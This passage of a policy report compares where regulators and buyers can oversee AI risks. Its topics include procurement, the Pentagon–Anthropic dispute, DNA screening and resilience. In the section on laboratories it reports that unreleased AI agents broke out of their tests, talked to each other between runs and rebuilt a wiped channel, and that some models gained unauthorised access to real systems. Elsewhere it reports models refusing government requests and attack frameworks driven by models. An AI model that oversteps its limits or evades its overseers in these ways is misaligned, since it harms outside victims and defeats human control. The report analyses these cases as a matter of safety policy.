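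| Risks it can affect | Faulty agents and large thefts of data | Malicious files and casual access to harmful models | Sexual images made by casual users, and children's access to unsuitable apps |

Apple and Google together removed 59 of the 102 listings in the January investigation, or 58 per cent. As a rough calculation, if 60 of every 100 sexual fakes come from store apps, the stores stop 58 per cent of those, and half the users affected move to a website, the stores would prevent about 17 of every 100 fakes (0.6 × 0.58 × 0.5). The 60 per cent and the half are invented, and the result is too high for the first few months because installed apps would keep working.

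The share of users who switch probably differs a lot between groups. A 13-year-old who can't find an app under "face swap" may give up, while an adult who wants to blackmail someone will look for a website or download a model. The same removals would prevent 28 of every 100 fakes by teenagers if 20 per cent of them switched, but between three and four of every 100 by blackmailers if 90 per cent of them did.

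## Public procurement and publicly financed exports

Payment companies got Civitai to change its rules by threatening to stop processing its payments. A government that buys AI has similar power over its suppliers. A public hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a scheduling agent that doesn't keep logs.

### How a purchase works as a rule

Entry conditions determine which companies may bid, and tests before the award show whether their products work. The contract can then require logs and incident reports, and give the buyer a right to audit them. The supplier has more reason to comply if the buyer can realistically switch to another.

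The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used several of these tools with Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes 18 months of vetting before the company received a Top Secret facility clearance. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model Anthropic supplied before approving it for use. They gave it prompts resembling real work and compared its behaviour with set baselines and people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

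Tests help only if they cover the version the buyer plans to use and the work it plans to use it for. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then had to adapt the service. A short trial with the agency's own questions would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

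### When one buyer can change a product for everyone

In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers soon offered these computers to all their customers, partly because a separate product line for the government would have cost more.

An AI supplier faces the same choice between changing its product for every customer and maintaining a separate government version. Suppose an integrator can add tamper-proof logs to its agent for $1 million, or maintain a separate version for $3 million. It will probably add the logs for everyone. But if a public buyer demands an extra confirmation step that would cost the integrator $5 million in private sales, the separate version is cheaper. Anthropic already makes a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers, so the Pentagon's terms need not affect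 its other customers.

Governments' share of AI spending is hard to measure because agencies often buy AI as part of a larger software contract. Researchers writing for Brookings in 2024 put the potential value of US federal AI contracts at about $4.6 billion in August 2023, up from $355 million a year earlier. Most of that was for defence, and agencies may never spend the full amount. Companies now spend $168 billion a quarter on cloud infrastructure. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that even the US government is a small customer for general-purpose AI.

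A government's influence can extend well beyond its own purchases if its terms also bind its contractors. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company estimated that the measures the government later took against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value.

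### What American rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Under President Biden, OMB told agencies in *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* to plan for AI's risks when buying it. The Trump administration replaced this policy with two memoranda in April 2025 and added a third in December.

Most of the safety rules are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its stated main aim is faster adoption, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. If the imaginary hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, an agent that only booked appointments might not count as high-impact, while one that decided which patients were urgent probably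 would. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have governed the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of Claude.

M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), concerns political neutrality and carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies had to revise their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and the memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

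| Rule | On safety | On cost, origin or neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, April 2025 | For high-impact AI, test before use, assess the effects, monitor performance, keep human oversight and offer appeals | Speed up adoption and remove obstacles to it |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Monitor performance and apply M-25-21 to high-impact purchases | Prefer American AI, avoid dependence on one supplier, and protect government data from use in commercial training |
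| M-26-04, December 2025 | Obtain documents about the model and a way for users to report bad outputs | Buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral |

The documents that M-26-04 requires could also help a buyer judge a model's safety, because a description of the model's tests may reveal what its maker didn't test. But Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that the memorandum also exempts some models under free, open-source licences.

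The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. Suppliers would have to disclose the AI systems they used in their work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft also barred AI components from foreign companies, so a veterans' hospital could not have bought an agent built on Kimi K2.6 through these contracts.

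The draft would also have weakened suppliers' own safety rules. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which would override conflicting commercial terms. The law firm gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its model maker obeyed every part of the clause, even though it had only accepted that maker's standard terms online and could not negotiate them.

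GSA published a narrower version in June, mainly about protecting data in language models. It pulled back from the broad licence and would give suppliers written notice and a chance to correct a breach before the government ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This version was still a proposal in July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the duties it would impose.

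### Canada's right to test

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. The department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on its possible effects, and publishes the results. Higher levels require outside review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

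When a department buys proprietary software, the directive also requires it to keep the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case. The department may let outsiders examine the system too. Without the right of access, a supplier could cite trade secrets and refuse to open its product after an accident. The directive's coverage is narrow, however, and wouldn't extend to the scheduling agent in most Canadian hospitals, because those hospitals answer to provinces.

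### How cities buy in practice

Rules for formal tenders don't help if staff obtain AI another way. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on semi-structured interviews with 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven American cities.

They found that cities often acquired AI without a formal tender. Staff could make small purchases, accept free trials or get new AI features through software the city already had. These routes spare cities a six-month tender for a cheap program, but they can bypass the people who check for risks. A department that bought 40 subscriptions at $25 a month each would spend $12,000 a year, which might not trigger a tender even if its staff used the tool to assess requests for housing.

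Nineteen interviews can't show how common such purchases are, but they suggest that a city should base its review on what an AI system will do, as Canada does, rather than on its price. The city could also require approval before anyone switches on a new AI feature in existing software.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest dispute over AI purchasing so far was about a supplier's limits on how its customer could use the product. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce them technically.

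In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, which he thought belonged to the president and the American people.

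At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

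### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
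| First ruling | Blocked the measures temporarily in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Struck down the designation on 27 August | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business | Lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond first. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The department's four-page justification warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The day after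 the designation, the official who wrote the justification told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

The majority in Washington was more concerned about future models. It held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Claude's restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government,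 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The evidence in the San Francisco case makes sabotage during an operation look very unlikely. The worry about later models is more reasonable, because tests before approval can miss rare behaviour. But that limitation applies to every supplier's models, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. If the department wanted a supplier with fewer restrictions, it could have chosen another one, and both Judge Lin and Anthropic accepted its right to do so.

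Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### Pressure towards fewer limits

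The Pentagon had persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions before designating the company a risk. The Pentagon could press hard because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

If models become cheap and interchangeable, large buyers will gain more of this power. They could use it to demand better logs and tests, or to make suppliers compete to offer the fewest restrictions. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI.

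Procurement is a particularly poor safeguard against surveillance, because the buyer is the possible source of harm. A supplier's contract is also a poor substitute for law, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and a less cautious company can replace Anthropic. If Congress instead required a warrant for the records Amodei described, "any lawful use" would no longer include buying them without one, whichever company supplied the AI.

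### Publicly financed exports

Governments also influence AI purchases abroad by helping to pay for them. President Trump's July 2025 order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Companies must name the countries they want to sell to and comply with American export controls.

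The order's main safety condition is that each package must include measures to protect its models and systems from attack. The order doesn't require companies to test whether an agent gives safe medical advice in the customer's language, or to tell a foreign hospital when the same agent has failed elsewhere. It is meant to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on America's rivals.

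Chinese finance usually restricts who can supply the goods. The Export-Import Bank of China's concessional loans generally require a Chinese contractor and at least half of purchases to come from China. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries and found many with broad confidentiality clauses and terms that let the lender cancel or demand early repayment. The study did not focus on AI, and such confidentiality makes it hard to know whether newer contracts contain safety conditions. China's rules for generative AI would not make up for missing conditions, since they exclude services offered only to foreigners.

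Export credit agencies in wealthy countries already check large projects for environmental and social harm before financing them, under a common approach agreed through the OECD. For AI systems, they could also require a test in local conditions and a duty to report incidents to the customer.

A borrower might then turn to a lender with fewer conditions, possibly in China, which is not an OECD member. The first lender could offset the cost of meeting its conditions with a slightly lower interest rate. On a $100 million loan, a rate one percentage point lower would initially save the borrower about $1 million a year, which could pay for a good deal of testing.

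### Contract terms that a buyer can check

A promise to provide "safe and responsible AI" gives a buyer almost nothing to enforce. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any serious commitment include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. The sample terms below apply this to the scheduling agent, with suggested numbers.

| Subject | Sample term | How the hospital can check it |
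|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agent must pass all 300 emergency messages in the hospital's test to a person before going live | Staff write the messages, keep them from the supplier, and use new ones after each major change |
| Logs | The supplier must record each message, action and model version for two years | Staff choose 20 bookings a month and try to reconstruct them |
| Incidents | A named manager must report any missed emergency within 72 hours of learning of it | Compare the reports with patients' complaints |
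| Changes | The supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing the model | Compare the version in the logs with the approved one |
| Audit | An auditor chosen by the hospital can inspect the system within ten working days | Use this right once in the first year, even if nothing has gone wrong |
| Stopping | Hospital staff can switch the agent off within 15 minutes without the supplier's help | Practise twice a year, with clerks taking over the bookings |
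| Leaving | The supplier must hand over all data in a usable format within 30 days | Load a sample into a rival's system before signing |

If the agent handles all 300 messages correctly, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than about one in 100 similar messages. The result is little help in predicting how the agent would handle emergencies that nobody thought to include in the test, so the hospital also needs the logs and complaints.

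Strict terms may raise the price or keep small suppliers from bidding. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking each supplier only for what that supplier controls, such as logs from the integrator.

### How much leverage buyers and lenders have

| Question | Public buyers | Export lenders |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the risky activity passes through them? | All the AI they formally buy, and contractors' work if the terms extend to it, but almost no crime | Only projects that need public finance |
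| How easily can others go elsewhere? | Suppliers with many private customers can refuse the terms, and staff can use free tools instead | Borrowers can leave if another country offers a loan with fewer conditions |
| What can they see? | Logs, tests and incidents, if the contract gives them access | Plans and accounts, but little daily use unless the borrower must report it |
| Can they stop or repair anything? | They can switch off their own system and withhold payment, but usually need the supplier to repair it | They can hold back later payments but have little power after the last one |
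| Which government can bind them? | Their own, with courts as a check on abuse | The lender's own government, while the borrower's government controls local use |

A single hospital or small city may be unable to get these terms from a large supplier, but joint purchasing can help. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, shares standard contract terms and a form on which suppliers describe their AI. Fifty hospitals that each spend $200,000 a year could together offer a supplier $10 million of business a year. They should still avoid all choosing the same agent, because one faulty update could then stop bookings in every hospital at once.

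## Matching the point of oversight to the risk: three worked cases

A hospital's contract can make a supplier test its scheduling agent and keep logs, but it can't stop a stranger from attacking the hospital with a downloaded model or show what happens in an experiment inside a laboratory. These risks begin in different places, so a regulator has to ask the five questions about each one. The same formula as before gives a rough measure of leverage: share reached × share caught × share that doesn't switch. Most of the shares are invented, and the tables mark them as assumed.

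### Misuse of widely available models

In November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers had adopted "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences. Attackers combine it with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models reached through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a health-care organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, and 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

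Removing the software from its main source did little to stop its spread. Artex, the framework that most concerned the NCSC, came out in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet up to 24 November, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers, so the count doesn't measure attacks.

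Anyone who supplies the attackers is a poor point of oversight, judged by the five questions. No single company handles most of the attacks, and an attacker can replace the model, the framework or the server. A supplier may also be unable to tell an attack from a legitimate test, and it loses control of whatever the attacker has downloaded. The targets are easier to regulate because every attack has to reach one, and a target's own government can require it to protect itself.

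Such a requirement could achieve a lot. None of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks was new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The frameworks are also easy for defenders to detect, at least for now, because they try so many things so quickly.

| Where a rule applies | Share reached (assumed) | Share caught (assumed) | Share that switches (assumed) | Attacks prevented per 100 |
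|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-sharing site that removes a framework | 80% | 100% | 95% | 4 |
| Closed-model services that block requests | 30% | 50% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Security duties on organisations that receive half the attacks | 50% | 60% | 30% | 21 |
| Security duties on organisations that receive nearly all the attacks | 90% | 60% | 10% | 49 |

In the last two rows, switching means that the attacker finds another victim. Wider duties cover more attacks and also leave fewer easy victims to switch to. The 60 per cent is well below "nearly everything" because many organisations will comply slowly or badly.

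Good practice may also become less effective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Britain's AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. But users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model of similar ability. If such models halved the share of attacks caught, the figure in the table's last row would fall from 49 to 24. The NCSC's reassuring statement describes the attacks of one autumn, and a week later the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier progress "changes the risk calculus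 for all organisations".

Some misuse also depends on a physical product, which a regulator can control outside the AI supply chain. A person who learned from a model how to make a dangerous virus would still need biological material, equipment and practical skill. Laboratories can order DNA online from companies, which can screen the requested sequence against those of known pathogens and toxins. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, partly because it works whether or not the buyer used AI.

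In the United States, screening was voluntary for most suppliers until the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

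- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- check who their customers are and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

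The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who may include the people most likely to avoid screening. A supplier with both kinds of customer might screen everyone for convenience, but nothing requires this. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the screening requirement to the whole market. Until one passes, a later president can revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

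Even a national law would leave other routes open. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*, quotes two American biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt warns that someone could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall points to the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers may adopt American screening.

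Secrecy can make partial screening more effective. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and that buyers shouldn't be able to tell which ones might let an order through. Suppose that 80 per cent screen, each catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and a buyer picks suppliers at random. A single dangerous order then has a 72 per cent chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). If the buyer needs three recognisable parts from three suppliers, the chance that at least one order is caught is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.28³). A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid this risk by ordering only from them.

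### One faulty agent in thousands of organisations

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how fast a shared product can fail. The faulty update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed, and computers crashed as they received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. In that time, it disabled an average of roughly 109,000 machines a minute, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand over the following days. A law requiring the company to report the fault within 72 hours could have helped the recovery, but it could not have limited the damage in the first 78 minutes.

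An AI agent can fail less visibly. Imagine that 5,000 hospitals and clinics use the same scheduling agent, each for 100 conversations a day. A new version mishandles an emergency in one of every 1,000 conversations, and staff notice one error in 20. (All these numbers are invented.) The agent makes 500 errors a day, so on average someone notices one within about an hour. That clinic may treat it as an isolated mistake, and the integrator may need a week to connect it to the new version and restore the old one, during which the agent would make another 3,500 errors.

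If the integrator had first sent the new version to 50 of the clinics, the agent would still have made about 20 errors before anyone noticed one, but over four days instead of an hour. Another week would have added only 35 more. A slow release limits the harm between the first complaint and the repair, which is when most of the harm in this example happens.

The table compares the places where a rule could apply if the fault is in the integrator's own software. Here, switching means moving to an agent with similar faults that the rule doesn't cover.

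| Who has the duty | Share reached (assumed) | Share caught (assumed) | Share that switches (assumed) | Errors prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 60% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| Integrator | 95% | 70% | 5% | 63 |
| Cloud provider | 70% | 5% | 10% | 3 |
| One careful hospital | 0.02% | 80% | 0% | 0.02 |
| All 5,000 hospitals and clinics | 100% | 30% | 0% | 30 |

The integrator has the most leverage because it can see the logs, correct the fault and decide how quickly a new version spreads. A model developer may see some of the conversations but not know how the agent should respond. A cloud provider could do little except shut down the bookings. A careful hospital can protect its own patients, and its complaint may warn others. If the integrator and the buyers catch errors independently, their duties together would prevent about 74 of every 100 errors (1 − 0.37 × 0.70).

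These answers change if the model itself causes the fault. A developer that changes a popular closed model could disrupt agents from hundreds of integrators at once, and only the developer could undo the change for all of them. Integrators could still limit the damage by testing the new model before moving customers to it, if the developer kept the old one running.

Defending against cyberattacks makes this kind of failure more likely. AI now finds software flaws so quickly that large technology companies may repair hundreds in one update, and the Linux project repaired more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Johnson notes that widespread patching seems to have caused some of the recent US outages. A regulator that demands rapid repairs should therefore also ask whether an organisation can keep working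 when a repair goes wrong.

### A dangerous system inside a laboratory

A model can cause harm without being released, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. No person directed the OpenAI agents' individual steps, and the agents communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, and that the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

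Downstream oversight would have had almost no leverage here. Integrators, app stores and buyers never handled the unreleased models, so their checks would have reached none of those models and had no effect, however well done. Hugging Face did detect an intrusion, but as a victim, after the agents had left the laboratory's control.

The laboratory can see the most because it has the models and the records of what they did. It can also stop a test, but it has commercial reasons to continue. Outside evaluators with permanent access could provide a check, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to such access in September 2026. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can warn a laboratory but can't make it stop.

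To apply the formula, suppose the law covers laboratories responsible for 80 per cent of dangerous internal projects, evaluators recognise half of those in time, and a tenth of the projects they recognise move beyond the law's reach. Evaluators with the power to stop a project would prevent 36 of every 100 dangerous projects (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). If they could only warn, and laboratories acted on half the warnings, they would prevent only 18. These shares are guesses, and for a risk this serious even preventing 36 leaves far too much danger.

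Compute controls can extend oversight by helping a government find a large undeclared project, but they can't show whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. No downstream company could make up for what these controls miss, because it would have even less evidence than the data centre's owner.

Evaluators also need enough time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a laboratory finished a new internal model every 30 days and a proper check took 45 days, it would produce about 12 models a year and check eight. It could hire more evaluators, run checks in parallel or build more slowly, but people outside the laboratory would not know it had to choose unless it published both numbers.

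### The case for resilience

Some attacks and faults will get past every control, so resilience, people's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, also matters. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments will need more resilience as training gets cheaper and the number of AI developers grows. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and controls on AI with a fixed level of ability might someday have to cover individuals.

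Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds, all of which a hospital could use against fraudulent emails, whichever model wrote them. Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence could include training staff to recognise suspicious messages and requiring a second person to approve access to sensitive files. Remedy could include backups and a practised paper booking system, which can keep the clinics open if an intruder still gets in.

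The RAND researcher Brian Jackson adds an economic argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He expects "normal AI accidents", drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene. He concludes that countries should compete for the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the cost of such accidents.

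On this view, a slower country could overtake a faster one. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion a year to accidents. Another starts using AI two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $15 billion a year. The second country's cumulative net benefit would pass the first's about 6.8 years after the first country started, since 60 × 6.8 ≈ 85 × 4.8. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether real accidents will cost this much. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, but they give a government that cares mainly about growth a reason to invest in safety.

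### Who would build it?

Resilience requires many institutions to work well at the same time. Hospitals must repair software, schools must keep backups, and agencies must warn both early and pay for help the hospitals and schools can't afford. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at such work, and that this makes a single order to an AI company tempting.

The incentives are also weak. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many people benefit from resilience while a few organisations bear the costs, so each organisation has a reason to let others pay. For example, if a hospital spends $100,000 on backups and staff training, it might prevent $300,000 of losses but keep only $60,000 of the benefit, because patients and neighbouring hospitals get the rest. The community gains overall, but the hospital loses $40,000.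 A grant of just over that amount would give the hospital a reason to spend the money, as would a law that required it.

Money alone won't coordinate the plans. Two hospitals may each plan to send emergency patients to the other, which would fail if the same attack closed both. Mengesha proposes a public register in which laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and government agencies state in advance what they would do in a given crisis. The register's staff could look for conflicts and gaps, and test the plans with drills. Companies might file vague promises or object to revealing their weaknesses, so the proposal would keep some plans confidential and could make companies forfeit a bond if they failed to act.

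This objection is a good reason to start with a few essential services, but not to rely on laboratory controls alone, because resilience would also have helped against some of the laboratory incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as exposed passwords. But a hospital can't prepare for everything a system more capable than its staff might do, and some harms may be too large to recover from. Mengesha accepts that prevention should remain the priority for risks to human survival.

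### Risks and points of oversight

| Risk | Where to act first | What to add | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Possible targets, through security duties and help with repairs | Laboratories, which can give defenders early access to strong models | Attacks on organisations that can't repair flaws fast enough |
| Dangerous pathogens | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Laboratory tests for biological abilities, vaccines and hospital planning | Short fragments, old machines and suppliers that don't screen |
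| A fault in a popular agent | The integrator | Buyers' logs, complaints and backup procedures | Errors that nobody notices |
| A dangerous system inside a laboratory | The laboratory, with outside evaluators who can stop a test | Owners of large computing clusters | Small, hidden projects |
| AI-written fraud | Banks and email providers | Closed-model services | Convincing messages that lead to ordinary-looking payments |
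| Remote sabotage of machines | Manufacturers and the authorities that approve their products | Grid operators and other owners, who can limit remote access | Machines already in use |
| Sexual images of real people | App stores and payment companies | Model hubs, before they publish a file | People who run their own models |

### How a combination can fail

Gaps in oversight can remain even when every organisation fulfils its duties. An integrator might test its emergency filter with one version of a model, while the developer tests the next version without the filter. If neither company tests the filter with the new version, it can fail even though both have passed their checks. A regulator could close this gap by making one company, usually the integrator, responsible for the combined product.

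Extra checks can also make each organisation less careful. Suppose three companies each independently catch 80 per cent of dangerous faults. Together they miss only 0.8 per cent (0.2³). If each relaxes because it expects the others to find the problem, and catches only 40 per cent, together they miss 21.6 per cent (0.6³), which is more than the 20 per cent that one careful company would miss alone. Regulators can reduce this danger by giving each company a different fault to look for and occasionally planting one to see who finds it.

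A strict rule may even push people towards models that nobody monitors. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed-model service, which identifies 30 of them. The government then requires proof of identity, and 60 of the criminals move to downloaded models. The service now identifies 20 of the remaining 40, so its success rate has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, but it finds 10 fewer criminals. A regulator that looks only at the success rate would conclude that the rule was working. Honest users may leave too, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to help it respond to the July break-in.
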